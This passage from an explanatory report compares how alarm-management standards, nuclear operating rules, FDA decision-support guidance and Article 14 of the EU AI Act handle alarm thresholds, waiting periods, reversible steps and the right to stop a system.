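The standards also let operators "shelve" an alarm, or silence it for a limited time. The system keeps a list of shelved alarms and restores each one when its time runs out. This is safer than the eight-hour silence in the sepsis simulations because the operator has at least looked at the alarm and decided that it can wait. The silence in the simulations began automatically after every alert, whether or not anyone had examined the patient.

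### The guidance side by side

The right to stop means something different in each row of the table. Under Article 14 it means stopping the AI system, while under the nuclear rules it means stopping the dangerous process itself. An operator who shelves an alarm only silences it.

| Guidance | Threshold | Waiting | Reversible steps | Right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No rule on where to set it or how to treat borderline outputs | No general time limit, but no action on a remote biometric match until two people confirm it | People must be able to reverse an output, but reversible actions get no special treatment | Overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state |
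| FDA guidance on decision support | No rule on cutoffs | No advice to clinicians, but software for urgent decisions counts as a device | Not covered | Exempt software must leave the decision to the clinician |
| Nuclear operating rules | Fixed trip points, often with an earlier point for manual shutdown | Fixed time limits for many faults | Choose the safer option when in doubt, even if restarting takes days | Operators may shut the reactor down on their own judgement |
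| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Set early enough for the operator to respond | Short delays to filter out noise, if there is time for them | Operators can shelve an alarm for a limited time | Left to each plant's operating procedures |
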